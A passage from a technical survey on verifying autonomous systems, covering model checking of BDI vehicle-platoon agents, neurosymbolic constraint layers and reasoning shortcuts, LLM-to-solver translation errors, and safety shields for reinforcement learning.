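The lane-change property, written as G ¬B *agreed* → G ¬*change-lane*, permits an agent to change lane before it receives the leader's agreement. In such a run the agent eventually believes the leader has agreed, so G ¬B *agreed* is false and the implication holds. Kamali and colleagues also give a stronger version that rules out the early lane change, ¬*change-lane* W B *agreed*, where *p* W *q* means that *p* holds until *q* does, or forever if *q* never does. For brevity, they print the other properties only in the weaker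 form.

The agent has 28 beliefs, 14 actions and messages, and 12 goals, which produced a model with 1,396 states and 2,361 transitions. This is tiny for a model checker, but AJPF has to run a whole interpreter to get from one state to the next. The check took about 20 minutes. Kamali, Dennis and colleagues (2016) reported about 12 hours in an earlier version of the article, and the conclusion of the 2017 version still mentions 12 hours for some properties.

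AJPF is too slow to check a whole platoon, and it cannot handle time limits. The team therefore divided the work. AJPF checked the individual agent without any timing. Uppaal, a model checker for state machines with clocks, checked the whole platoon with each agent reduced to its inputs and outputs. With a leader and three followers, Uppaal needed less than 3 seconds to check properties such as these:

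- A vehicle receives the leader's agreement only after the gap has opened.
- Joining takes between 50 and 90 seconds, given the assumed durations of the manoeuvres.

The two sets of results can be combined because no property mixes beliefs with time limits and the agents' computation takes so little time that it can be ignored. An algorithm did most of the reduction of the agent, but the team built the final Uppaal model by hand. The claim to have verified the actual code therefore applies to each vehicle's decisions, not to the timing of the platoon.

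The proof also assumes reliable radio communication, so it does not cover what the vehicles do when they lose contact with each other. If communication fails permanently, the platoon should dissolve, but the verified code contains no procedure for this. Adding one, along with a procedure for shorter delays, made the state space too large for AJPF to verify any property.

The environment model caused another problem. In the team's first version, every lane change the agent requested succeeded. The agent had no plans for a failed lane change, and the checker could not detect this omission because no lane change failed in the model. The team discovered the mistake in simulation and corrected the environment model, then the agent.

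### What the proof covers

Each platoon property connects beliefs to actions. Suppose a learned detector estimates that the vehicle in front is 15 metres away when the real distance is 40. The agent then believes that it is close enough and switches on automatic steering much too early. This run still satisfies the verified property, and the proof is still correct, because the property only forbids automatic steering when the agent has never believed that it is close enough.

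A learned detector can also give the agent input that the proof does not cover. Kamali and colleagues found it infeasible to try every combination of sensor reports and messages, so their environment model produces only the combinations they expected in practice. They acknowledge that this does not show that the code is correct for completely unanticipated input. A detector that switches between "close" and "not close" from one camera frame to the next might produce such input, and then even the connection from beliefs to actions would have no proof.

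Dennis and colleagues accept that their guarantees cover only the system's decisions, not its effects on the world. They defend this limit by arguing that nobody can model the real world exactly. A proof about a robot and its surroundings would also depend on assumptions, but these would be hidden in the code of a large model, where even the modellers might overlook them. If the proof covers only decisions, assumptions about the world can be added explicitly, one by one.

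They illustrate this with a robot that searches a 3 × 3 grid for a person trapped under rubble. AJPF showed that if the robot never believes that it sees a person, it eventually believes that it has visited every square. This doesn't yet imply that the robot will find anyone. Dennis and colleagues then added three assumptions:

- The robot believes that it sees a person exactly when the two are in the same square.
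- The robot is always right about which square it is in.
- The person stays in one square.

An automatic prover used these assumptions and AJPF's result to show that the robot will eventually find the person. The proof fails if the person can move, because they might crawl from an unsearched square into one the robot has already searched.

This separation also helps after an accident. If the robot leaves without the person, investigators can look up whether it believed it had seen someone. If it did, the plans are at fault. If it didn't, the investigators should examine the sensors or the assumption that the person stayed still. A network that turns camera images directly into motor commands has no stored belief to look up.

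Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell (2022), in *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments*, propose a design that would give operators such reasons on request. In their example, a rover in a nuclear waste store is heading for waypoint B but turns towards waypoint C. When the operator asks why, the system reports that its sensors indicate an obstacle on the way to B. It can also show the camera image so that the operator can judge whether there is an obstacle. An inspector could also ask why the rover can't go to a forbidden place, and the system would try out the instruction internally and report what blocks it. The paper left implementing the design for future work.

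The defence by Dennis and colleagues works well for diagnosing failures, but less well for preventing them. The assumption about the robot's sensors has to be true at every step. If a learned detector is wrong in one frame out of a thousand, the assumption is false and the theorem no longer applies, so we can't conclude from it that the robot finds the person, or even that it does so 99.9 per cent of the time. Dennis and colleagues suggest combining model checking with probabilistic results where an assumption cannot be guaranteed.

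To prove a safety property, it is often enough to assume that a belief is true whenever the agent has it, which makes the belief knowledge in Rosenschein's sense. The agent must not believe "close enough" when the vehicle is too far away, but it may fail to believe it when the vehicle is close enough. AJPF can establish what follows from the belief, but the designer still has to show that the belief is knowledge.

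### Where learning enters

Kamali and colleagues consider the lack of built-in learning a drawback of BDI agents, and many researchers have tried to add it. Agiollo and Omicini reviewed 98 papers that combine machine learning with BDI agents or similar systems. They count a system as similar if its parts can be matched to those of a BDI agent, so a language model that keeps notes about its surroundings qualifies. Half of the papers use large language models. Agiollo and Omicini sort the papers by which part of the agent learning supports or replaces. Of the 98 papers, 81 concern planning, the representation of beliefs, or both. Only eight concern sensing, and seven concern belief revision, which resolves conflicts between new information and old beliefs.

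For an earlier proof about the agent's code to remain valid, the code that AJPF checked must still make the choices, and the agent must still have a definite lookup for its beliefs. The table applies these two conditions to five places where a designer might put a learned component.

| Task of the learned component | What happens to the proof about the agent's code |
|---|---|
| Turning sensor data into beliefs | It survives if the checker tried every sequence of reports that the component can produce. Whether the beliefs are true needs separate evidence |
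| Recommending an action, which written plans may accept or reject | It survives if the checker tried every possible recommendation |
| Choosing among the applicable plans | It survives if the checker tried every applicable plan at each choice. It is void if the checker relied on a fixed order of plans |
| Writing new plans while the agent runs | It is void as soon as the agent can use a new plan, until someone checks the enlarged program |
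| Holding the beliefs in a network's parameters | It is void, because there is no longer a definite lookup that settles whether the agent believes *p* |

The review contains examples of the safer arrangements. In Wei and Hindriks's robot, a learned classifier identifies objects, and a program in the BDI language GOAL reasons about them. Montagna and colleagues connected a learned decision tree to an agent written in Jason, a version of AgentSpeak. The agent receives the tree's suggestions as beliefs and decides whether to follow them or rely on knowledge written down by experts. If a checker has tried the agent with every possible suggestion, engineers can retrain the tree without redoing the proof, as long as its suggestions come from the same fixed list.

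Language models cause more difficulty when they store or interpret the beliefs. Some of the reviewed systems keep beliefs as ordinary text. A program can search the text for "the side aisle is clear", but if the text reads "nobody seems to be in the side aisle", the language model has to decide whether that means the same thing. Its answer may change with the wording of the question. The designer can still write the formula B *clear*, but has no fixed rule for checking whether it is true.

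Luckcuck and colleagues avoid this problem by leaving the main decisions to a BDI agent and restricting learning to narrower functions, such as classifying images. Their design therefore belongs in the top row of the table. They add that it should also suit agents that learn new plans, as long as the component that produces explanations can read those plans. That access is enough for an explanation but not for a proof, because a check finished before the agent learned a plan did not include it. If each check takes about 20 minutes, as it did for the platoon, a vehicle that needs a new plan in the middle of a lane change cannot wait for the result.

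Most of the reviewed research is on beliefs and planning, and little is on sensing, where a proof is easier to preserve. Agiollo and Omicini suggest that this is partly because learned components are hard to verify. Few researchers attempt the steps that call for formal checks, such as generating desires and revising beliefs. Agiollo and Omicini also found no framework that supports advanced learned sensing in established BDI languages such as Jason and AgentSpeak, although that combination would still allow the agent's plans to be checked.

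## Neurosymbolic systems, with logic in training, in the output layer or in a solver

A BDI agent with a learned detector keeps its written plans separate from its neural network. A neurosymbolic system combines logic and the network more closely, so that logical rules affect what the network learns or what the system outputs. Designers can penalise the network during training for breaking the rules. They can build the rules into the network's last layer, which produces the final answer. Or they can give the rules to a separate reasoner, which draws conclusions from the network's output. These designs differ in whether the network can still break a rule after training.

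### A penalty during training

Training adjusts a network's numbers to reduce its loss, which measures how bad its outputs are on the training examples. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, add a term for breaking a logical rule. They treat each output as the probability that some statement is true, independently of the others. Up to a constant factor, the semantic loss is then

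−log P(the outputs satisfy the rule).

Suppose the warehouse vehicle's camera network must assign each object to exactly one of three classes, and for some image it gives "person" 0.6, "forklift" 0.3 and "pallet" 0.2. Three combinations satisfy the rule:

- only "person" is true: 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.336
- only "forklift" is true: 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.096
- only "pallet" is true: 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.056

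Together they have probability 0.488, so the loss is −ln 0.488, or about 0.72. The loss falls towards zero if training moves the outputs towards 1, 0 and 0, but also if it moves them towards 0, 0 and 1, even if the object is a person. Xu and colleagues therefore add the semantic loss to an ordinary loss that compares the outputs with the correct answer.

Because the semantic loss doesn't need the correct answer, it can use unlabelled images. With labels for only 100 handwritten digits, it raised a simple network's accuracy from 78.5 to 98.4 per cent. The semantic loss also has the same value for any two logically equivalent formulas, whereas penalties based on fuzzy logic, which replaces true and false with degrees of truth, can differ between them. When Xu and colleagues tried one way of writing "exactly one" in fuzzy logic, the penalty was constant, so the network could learn nothing from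 it.

After training, engineers remove the penalty, and the network computes its outputs from the image and its learned weights alone. A low loss means that the outputs mostly satisfied the rule on the training images. But networks that give the same outputs on those images can give different outputs on others, so even if the loss is exactly zero, a new image could still produce 0.9 for both "person" and "forklift".

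Networks trained with a penalty for breaking a rule often still break it. Xu and colleagues trained a network to find the shortest path through a 4 × 4 grid with some connections missing, under the rule that the output must be a connected path between the two given points. The penalty raised the share of valid paths on test grids from 7.0 to 69.9 per cent. In a second task, ranking four kinds of sushi by a person's taste, it raised the share of valid rankings from 2.7 to 55.3 per cent. These are large improvements, but about three paths in ten still broke the rule. Tests can only estimate how often a network trained this way will break the rule on similar inputs.

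### An output layer that cannot break the rule

Ahmed, Teso and colleagues (2022), in *Semantic Probabilistic Layers for Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, instead replace the network's last layer. Their layer multiplies the probability of each complete answer by 1 if the answer satisfies the rule and by 0 if it doesn't, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

p(*y* | *x*) = q(*y* | *x*) · c(*x*, *y*) / Z(*x*)

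Here q(*y* | *x*) is the probability of answer *y* for input *x* before the rule applies, c is the 1 or 0, and Z is the sum of q · c over all answers. In the warehouse example Z is 0.488, the number whose logarithm gave the semantic loss. After the rule applies, "only person" has a probability of about 0.69 (0.336 / 0.488), "only forklift" 0.20 and "only pallet" 0.11. "Person and forklift" falls from 0.144 to zero.

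The network's numbers affect q but not c, so training cannot give a forbidden answer a positive probability. The guarantee therefore covers every input and every network, including a retrained one, as long as some permitted answer has a positive probability to begin with.

A simpler layer is enough for rules of the form "if these classes are present, so is that one". For the rule "every person is an obstacle", the constraint module in *Multi-Label Classification Neural Networks with Hard Logical Constraints* (2021), by Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz, sets the score for "obstacle" to the larger of the network's scores for "obstacle" and "person". If the network gives "obstacle" 0.3 and "person" 0.8, the layer raises "obstacle" to 0.8. "Obstacle" is then present whenever "person" is, whatever threshold engineers set for counting a class as present. With several rules, the layer takes the maximum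 over all of them. The rules must be stratified, meaning that the layer can settle each class before it uses the absence of that class in another rule.

Stoian and colleagues built a similar layer for numerical outputs. According to *A Probabilistic Neuro-symbolic Layer for Algebraic Constraint Satisfaction* (2025), their layer handles inequalities that must all be true, such as "speed at most 2 and distance at least 3", but not alternatives joined by "or". The 2025 paper extends semantic probabilistic layers to rules that mix logical and continuous variables.

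The main difficulty is computing Z. With 100 yes-or-no outputs there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible answers, far too many to add up one by one. Ahmed and colleagues compile the rule into a circuit of additions and multiplications that reuses shared parts of the sum. The time to compute Z is then at most proportional to the size of this circuit times the size of a second circuit that represents q. For "exactly one of *n*", compiling reduces the work from about *n*² steps to about *n*, but Xu and colleagues note that exact compilation is theoretically hard for some rules. The amount of work also depends on the form of the rule. *Deep Learning with Logical Constraints* (2022), a survey, describes an earlier layer called MultiPlexNet, which needs a separate branch for every permitted case. Ahmed and colleagues calculate that their path-finding tasks would need trillions of branches.

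They tested their layer on 12 × 12 terrain maps from the computer game Warcraft II, where the network had to find the path between opposite corners with the lowest total terrain weight. A network trained with semantic loss produced a valid path on 61.2 per cent of the maps, and one with the new layer did so on all of them. The share of paths that exactly matched the reference answer rose from 59.4 to 78.2 per cent. The new layer's remaining paths differed from the reference but usually had a similar total weight.

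The learned component cannot break the rule in this design, but the rule only constrains how the output symbols relate to each other. If the camera network classifies a crouching person as a pallet with near certainty, the layer outputs only "pallet", which satisfies the "exactly one" rule. Unlike a shield, the layer also does not check what an action may lead to.

### A reasoner behind the network

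DeepProbLog is a programming language that connects neural networks to a probabilistic version of Prolog. The network recognises concepts in the input, and written rules infer the final answer from those concepts. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, illustrate such systems with a car that must stop exactly when a pedestrian or a red light is in view:

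*pedestrian* ∨ *red* ↔ *stop*

Suppose the network assigns a dashcam image a probability of 0.9 for "red light" and 0.2 for "pedestrian". DeepProbLog adds up the probabilities of all combinations of concepts that imply *stop*. Both together have probability 0.18, a red light alone 0.72 and a pedestrian alone 0.02, so the probability of *stop* is 0.92. The number of combinations doubles with each additional concept, so DeepProbLog also compiles its rules into circuits.

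Designers often know the correct action for each training image but not which concepts were present, because labelling every concept is expensive. They can still train the network, since the reasoner's calculation is differentiable. If the correct action was to stop, training adjusts the network's weights to make *stop* more probable. With no labels to show the network what a pedestrian is, training can do this by raising the probability of "pedestrian", "red light" or both.

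In DeepProbLog, an action that contradicts the rules and the reported concepts has probability zero, so the learned component cannot make the system choose it. Like the guarantee for the vehicle platoon, this one connects the agent's actions to its beliefs. It does not ensure that the concept "pedestrian" corresponds to actual pedestrians.

### Reasoning shortcuts

A network can satisfy every rule and give the right answer every time while its concepts have the wrong meanings. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) analyses this failure, called a reasoning shortcut. In the driving example, the network may learn to apply the concept "red light" to both red lights and pedestrians, and never use "pedestrian". The car still stops whenever it should. More training data doesn't help, even if it includes every combination of lights and pedestrians,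 because the faulty network and a correct one choose the same action on every image.

In Rosenschein's sense of knowledge, a car whose "red light" output is on knows that there is a red light or a pedestrian, which is all it needs to know to stop. This becomes a problem when engineers reuse the network with a rule that treats the two differently. In the 2023 paper's example, they put it in an autonomous ambulance that may ignore red lights in an emergency but must still stop for pedestrians.

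| What is ahead | "Red light" output | "Pedestrian" output | Car with the ordinary rule | Ambulance in an emergency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Off | Off | Drives on, correctly | Drives on, correctly |
| A red light | On | Off | Stops, correctly | Drives on, correctly |
| A pedestrian | On | Off | Stops, correctly | Drives at the pedestrian |
| Both | On | Off | Stops, correctly | Drives at the pedestrian |

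The ambulance obeys its written rule in every row, since according to its concepts there is never a pedestrian.

The shortcut can do harm even in the original vehicle. An operator who asks why the car stopped for a pedestrian will get the answer "red light". An engineer may try to prove that the car always stops for pedestrians, using the network's own output as the definition of "pedestrian". The proof will succeed, but only because that output is never on. The shortcut does not make the car's decisions worse if the car applies only the ordinary rule, on roads like those in its training data.

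Marconato and colleagues showed how to count the possible shortcuts. They consider every mapping from true combinations of concepts to reported ones, and keep the mappings that always lead to the right action. With only "pedestrian" and "red light", there are four true combinations. "Neither" must be reported as "neither", because no other combination implies driving on. Each of the other three can be reported as any of the three combinations that imply stopping. This gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 mappings, of which one is correct and 26 are shortcuts. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries in the rules. In this example, swapping "pedestrian" and "red light" leaves the condition for stopping, "pedestrian or red light", unchanged.

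The count shows what a network could learn, but not how often networks learn shortcuts. To measure this, Marconato and colleagues trained networks with DeepProbLog, semantic loss and Logic Tensor Networks, a method based on fuzzy logic. For each method they collected 30 networks that fitted the training data almost perfectly. When the task was to say whether the number of ones among three bits was odd, every network learned a shortcut. When the task was to add two handwritten digits, 96.7 per cent of the networks trained with DeepProbLog learned a shortcut, as did 82.9 per cent with semantic loss and 100 per cent with Logic Tensor Networks. The training data contained every combination of bits or digits.

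A network that looks at both digits together can, for instance, swap them without changing the sum. When the networks had to process each part of the input separately, none used shortcuts in either task. But this was not enough when the training data contained only 16 of the 100 possible pairs of digits, each with two even or two odd digits. The networks then had F1 scores between 85 and 99 on the sums and below 1 on the digits themselves. The F1 score counts both misses and false alarms, and a perfect score is 100.

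The result was less extreme on BDD-OIA, a collection of dashcam images of real traffic in which a system has to recognise 21 concepts and choose among moving forward, stopping and turning left or right. DeepProbLog scored 71.4 on the actions but only 39.4 on the concepts. A network trained directly on labelled concepts scored 60.3 on them, so the difficulty of the images doesn't explain the whole gap.

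### Remedies for shortcuts

The most direct remedy is to label the concepts as well as the actions. On BDD-OIA, this raised DeepProbLog's concept score from 39.4 to 60.5, though its action score fell from 71.4 to 68.2. The remedy didn't work for left turns, because many of the relevant labels were wrong. Labelling also takes a lot of work. In the worst case, ruling out every shortcut requires labelled examples of every combination of concepts, and 21 yes-or-no concepts have about two million combinations.

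An extra training term that spreads the predictions more evenly over the concepts raised the concept score to 48.1, and it needs no labels.

Designers can also add tasks that require the network to keep the concepts apart. Marconato and colleagues trained networks on three pairs of digits. Networks that learned only to add the pairs scored about zero on recognising the digits, while those that learned to add and multiply the same pairs scored 98 or more with each of the three methods. For the car, ambulance trips might serve as the second task, since ambulance drivers stop for pedestrians but not for red lights.

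More varied examples of the same task can help too. Suppose a network is trained only on 3 + 2 = 5 and 4 + 5 = 9. It can get both sums right while reading 2 as 4, 3 as 1, 4 as 3 and 5 as 6. If engineers add 5 + 5 = 10, it has to read 5 correctly, and therefore 4 as well. Adding 5 + 3 = 8 then forces it to read 3 correctly, and therefore 2.

Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, use only a handful of labelled examples. Their method averages the network's internal representations of each concept's examples to form a prototype, then classifies new inputs by their distance from the prototypes. They report that the network learns significantly better concepts on artificial tasks and on the driving dataset BDD-OIA. The theory behind the method assumes that examples of different concepts form separate clusters, which is easier to satisfy for digits than for street scenes.

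None of this has solved the problem for real traffic. The August 2026 version of the overview by Marconato and colleagues compares ten remedies. Four, including labelled concepts and prototypes, have results for BDD-OIA, and none of those four prevented all shortcuts. Some of the newest tests use smaller problems. *Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (2026) reduces BDD-OIA to six concepts and a choice between stopping and driving forward, and *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) tests extra rules on sums of the digits 0 to 4. Success on either would be weak evidence that a method works for a driving system with 21 concepts.

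If engineers can't remove a shortcut, they can try to find out which concepts it affects. A method called bears trains five to ten networks that all choose the right actions but are pushed to use different concepts. One might report pedestrians as red lights, and another might do the reverse. Their averaged predictions are uncertain for "pedestrian" and "red light" but certain for "green light", because the networks can't differ on it and still choose the right actions. As a precaution, a vehicle could then treat an uncertain "pedestrian" as a pedestrian. Engineers can also use the uncertainty to decide which images are worth labelling.

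### Language models that translate for a solver

A language model can also translate a problem from ordinary language into formulas and pass them to a solver such as Z3, which works out what follows. Designers hope the solver will prevent the reasoning mistakes that language models make by themselves.

Suppose a system must decide whether the rule "only vehicles with a permit may enter aisle 4" and the fact that vehicle 12 has a permit imply that vehicle 12 may enter. The correct translation of the rule is *may-enter → permit*. The solver checks whether the rule, the fact and "vehicle 12 may not enter" can all be true together. They can, since there may be other conditions for entering, so the conclusion doesn't follow. But if the language model translates the rule as *permit → may-enter*, the three statements can't all be true, so the solver correctly returns "unsat" and the system concludes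 that the vehicle may enter.

*Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) lists this reversal among the common types of mistranslation, along with a wrong connective, a missing or added "not", and confusion between "all" and "some". When a problem has several sentences, a language model may also leave out a premise or invent one.

*Draft-and-Prune* (2026) distinguishes translations that are too badly formed for the solver to run from those that run but have the wrong meaning. Recent methods have nearly eliminated the badly formed ones on some tests, with up to 99 per cent of formulas syntactically correct in *NL2LOGIC* (2026). This figure doesn't measure whether the formulas mean what the sentences mean, because a mistranslation such as *permit → may-enter* can also be syntactically correct.

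*From Hypothesis to Premises* (2025) tested how well GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 translate text into logic by giving their translations to symbolic solvers and counting correct answers. Since the solvers did all the inference, wrong answers suggested translation errors. Accuracy was high on ProntoQA and ProofWriter, whose sentences follow fixed templates. It fell sharply on FOLIO and AR-LSAT, where the wording varies more and much of the logical structure is implicit. Newer language models may do better, but written safety rules are more like the text in FOLIO and AR-LSAT than the templated sentences. Counting correct answers can also overstate the quality of the translation, because two wrong formulas may happen to give the right answer. Marconato and colleagues mention a related finding by Stein and colleagues, that programs written by language models scored well even though their symbols were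 badly grounded.

*Know Your Limits* (2026) separates the two kinds of error in legal reasoning by giving the same formulas to Z3 and to the language model that wrote them. If their answers differ, the language model hasn't followed the formulas. Yet for several language models, this informal reasoning over the formulas was the most accurate method tested, ahead of the solver. This is probably because a language model can fill in a missing premise from the ordinary meanings of the words, while the solver can use only what the formulas state. A designer who lets the language model draw the conclusion may therefore get more correct answers, but gives up the guarantee that they follow from the formulas.

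The simplest way researchers have tried to catch mistranslations is to send the solver's error messages back to the language model for correction. *Improving Symbolic Translation of Language Models for Logical Reasoning* (2026) reports that smaller models have trouble using these messages. A reversed rule also produces no error message. *Adaptive Selection of Symbolic Languages for Improving LLM Logical Reasoning* (2025) describes a method called ∀uto∃val, which translates a formula into ordinary language and back, then checks that the result is logically consistent with the original. The check starts from the formula, not the written rule, so *permit → may-enter* can become "vehicles with a permit may enter", return unchanged and pass, although the written rule was different.

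*FOL-Proof* (2026) starts from the written sentence instead. A fixed procedure that uses no language model turns a linguistic analysis of the sentence into formulas. Z3 then checks whether the language model's translation is logically equivalent to them. If the analysis of "only" is right, this check rejects the reversed rule.

When the solver's verdict is final, the language model cannot make the solver draw an invalid conclusion, but the system can still break the written rule if the model gives the solver a different one. The conclusion is guaranteed to follow from the formulas, but it may be false if one of them, such as the record of vehicle 12's permit, is out of date.

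## Shields, which permit only actions that keep safety possible

A shield restricts an agent's actions, much as a neurosymbolic output layer restricts a network's answers. The shield permits an action only if the agent will still have a way to stay safe afterwards.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) proposed shields for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns a policy by trial and error. The agent receives a numerical reward after each action, and training adjusts the policy to increase the reward. Designers can give accidents a negative reward, but the agent then has to cause some accidents before it learns to avoid them, and it may still cause one after training.

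A shield has to act well before anything goes wrong. Alshiekh and colleagues point out that a car heading for a cliff must brake long before it reaches the edge. In another of their examples, a controller opens and closes the inlet valve of a 100-litre hot-water tank, which must never overflow or run dry. Water flows in at 1 to 2 litres per second while the valve is open, and flows out at 0 to 1 litre per second whether it is open or closed. To limit wear, the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds. The level may rise by 6 litres before the controller can close a newly opened valve, so the shield must already forbid opening it at 95 litres. It must also forbid closing the valve at 3 litres or less.

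The agent's task in this example is to save energy. Nobody knows exactly how the heater's consumption depends on the water level, so the agent learns this by trial and error. The shield's model can leave the heater out, because the heater doesn't affect whether the tank overflows.

### Before or after the agent's choice

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) surveys the method and describes two places for a shield. A post-shield checks the action the agent has chosen and, if it is unsafe, replaces it with a safe one, such as braking. This works with any learning algorithm, but it can distort training. If the agent chooses "drive" and the shield substitutes "stop", the algorithm may credit "drive" with the reward for stopping. Engineers can avoid this by crediting the action the system carried out.

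A pre-shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) presents TempestPy, a software library in which this list becomes a mask that removes the forbidden actions from the agent's options. The learning algorithm must support such masks, as versions of several common algorithms do.

### Computing the safe actions

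Reinforcement learning usually models the agent's surroundings as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of a set of states, the actions available in each state, and the probabilities of the next states for each action. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action.

To rule out accidents altogether, designers drop the probabilities and turn the MDP into a two-player safety game. The agent chooses an action, and then its opponent, the environment, chooses any next state that the MDP allows after that action. The agent wins if the play never reaches an unsafe state. For a drone, treating the wind as an opponent means that an action counts as safe only if it is safe in every wind that the model allows.

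A tool then computes the set D of dangerous states, from which the environment can force an accident:

1. Put every unsafe state into D.
2. Add every state in which each available action has at least one possible outcome in D.
3. Repeat step 2 until it adds nothing new.
4. In each state outside D, permit exactly those actions whose possible outcomes all lie outside D.

The time this takes grows only in proportion to the size of the game.

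Könighofer and colleagues illustrate the algorithm with a delivery drone on a city grid, with columns 1 to 6 and rows A to F. A south-west wind may push the drone off course to the north-east. Cells 5A and 5B contain a building. In the part of the game that the survey works out, a drone in cell 4A can fly north or east:

| Action in 4A | If the wind doesn't interfere | If the wind pushes the drone |
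|---|---|---|
| North | 4B, which is free | 5B, a crash |
| East | 5A, a crash | 5B, a crash |

Whichever action a drone in 4A takes, the wind can push it into 5B, so the algorithm adds 4A to D in the first round, even though the drone has not hit anything and may well reach 4B unharmed if it flies north. The shield then forbids flying east from 3A, since the drone could end up in 4A. Later rounds add cells from which the wind can force a crash in two or three steps.

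### Why the guarantee holds for every policy

Let W be the set of all states outside D. Every state in W has at least one permitted action. If it had none, each of its actions would have a possible outcome in D, and step 2 would have added the state to D. If the system starts in W and the agent takes only permitted actions, every outcome possible in the model is also in W. By induction, the system stays in W forever, and W contains no unsafe states. "The system is in W" is therefore an invariant, like the one in Lamport's proof about the message buffer.

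This proof does not depend on how the agent chooses among the permitted actions, so it covers a trained network, an untrained one that acts at random, and even one that heads for the building whenever it can. A shield therefore provides the stronger promise, "for every policy π and every behaviour *e* in E".

The proof depends on the environment model, the starting state, the shield's information about the current state, and every action passing through the shield. If a gust can carry the drone two cells but the model allows for only one, the shield may permit an action that leads into the building.

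The shield also blocks no more actions than necessary. It blocks an action only if some possible outcome lies in D, where the environment can force an accident, so any shield with the same guarantee must block that action too.

In one of the survey's experiments, the agent was a drone that had to deliver packages while avoiding buildings and a second drone, modeled as trying to collide with it. The shielded agent never crashed, even during training. The unshielded agent eventually learned to avoid collisions and earned a similar reward, but it took many times longer and crashed repeatedly while learning. Könighofer and colleagues warn that a shield can also slow learning, because an agent may learn something useful from exploring unsafe states.

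The package's arrival is a liveness property, which the shield alone does not guarantee. A shield can stop the drone from draining its battery too far from its destination, which keeps arrival possible. But the agent still has to fly there, so guaranteeing arrival requires an assumption about the agent, for instance that it keeps trying random actions.

### Permitting a small risk

A strict shield treats a one-in-a-million failure the same as a likely one. If a sensor can fail at all, the opponent in the game can make it fail at every step, and W may be empty. A probabilistic shield keeps the probabilities of the MDP and permits some risk. It usually considers only accidents within a limited number of steps, such as the length of a mission, because even a tiny risk that recurs at every step will almost certainly cause an accident eventually.

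Pranger and Könighofer define the risk of taking action *a* in state *s* as

risk(*s*, *a*) = Σ P(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) · *m*(*s*′),

where the sum runs over the possible next states *s*′, and *m*(*s*′) is the lowest probability of an accident in the remaining steps that any policy could achieve from *s*′. The shield permits an action if its risk is at most some limit that the designer sets. This definition is optimistic, because it assumes that the agent will behave as safely as possible from the next step on.

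Könighofer and colleagues tested a shield that looked 20 steps ahead, with limits of 0, 0.03 and 0.05, on a drone that the wind had a 5 per cent chance of displacing. Without a shield, the drone learned to take the shortest route, through a narrow gap between buildings. With a limit of 0, it flew all the way round the buildings. With a limit of 0.03 or 0.05, it still flew between them but kept slightly further from the walls. It earned more reward with these two limits than with a limit of 0 or no shield.

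The optimism becomes a problem when risks add up. In another of the survey's examples, an agent takes four steps, and at each step it chooses between action A, which is harmless, and action B, which leads to disaster with probability 0.1. The designer wants the total probability of disaster to be at most 0.1, so the agent can afford to take B once. At the first step the shield permits B, because the agent could take A from then on. If the agent survives, the same reasoning permits B at the second step, and again at the third and fourth. An agent that takes B every time meets disaster with probability

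1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.34.

The survey acknowledges this but still favors judging each step alone. Shields that account for past risks are hard to compute, and they restrict an agent because of risks it has already survived.

A limit on each step does give a weaker guarantee for the whole run. Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, proved that if every permitted action has a risk of at most λ, the starting state is safe and the agent never runs out of permitted actions, then the probability of an accident within *n* steps is at most

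1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ.

With λ = 0.1 and *n* = 4, the bound equals the 0.34 total in the four-step example, so it cannot be improved in general. To bring the total down to 0.1, the designer would have to lower λ to about 0.026, and the shield would then forbid B, even though taking it once would be acceptable. The bound no longer applies when no action meets the limit, because TempestPy then permits the least risky action, which may still be very risky.

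### Shields that keep track of risk

A shield with memory could permit B once and then forbid it. But memory doesn't solve the problem in general, as Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) show in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*. In their example, a coin toss sends the agent left or right, and on either side it can take a safe action or a fatal one. The probability of disaster must be at most 0.5. A policy that takes the fatal action on only one side is therefore acceptable, but one that takes it on both sides always ends in disaster.

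Suppose the coin has sent the agent left and the agent chooses the fatal action. The shield has no information about what the agent would have done on the right. If it blocks the action, it interferes with an acceptable policy. If it permits the action on the left and, for the same reason, on the right, it lets the unacceptable policy through. Heck and colleagues proved that for every limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is an MDP in which no shield can both keep all policies within the limit and leave all acceptable policies alone. The strict shield does both when the limit is 0.

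Designers therefore have to decide which risks to permit. Heck and colleagues do this with a log of an agent's choices. They start with a shield that permits only the safest actions, then go through the log and add each choice if every policy the enlarged shield permits would stay within the limit. In the coin-toss example, the shield permits whichever fatal action comes first in the log and blocks the other. An agent can also extend its shield from its own experience, but only between runs, because extending it during a run may permit an unsafe policy.

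Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli (2026), in *SC2*, instead make the agent declare in advance how it will divide up the risk. Their method, SC², also handles richer specifications, in which one probability appears inside another. They tested it with requirements such as

P≥0.9( G P≥0.6( G ¬*unsafe* ) ).

The inner part, P≥0.6(G ¬*unsafe*), is true in a state if the agent has at least a 60 per cent chance of never reaching an unsafe state from there. The whole formula requires at least a 90 per cent chance that the agent passes only through such states. An engineer might want this if a person has to take over whenever the agent's chance of staying safe falls below 60 per cent.

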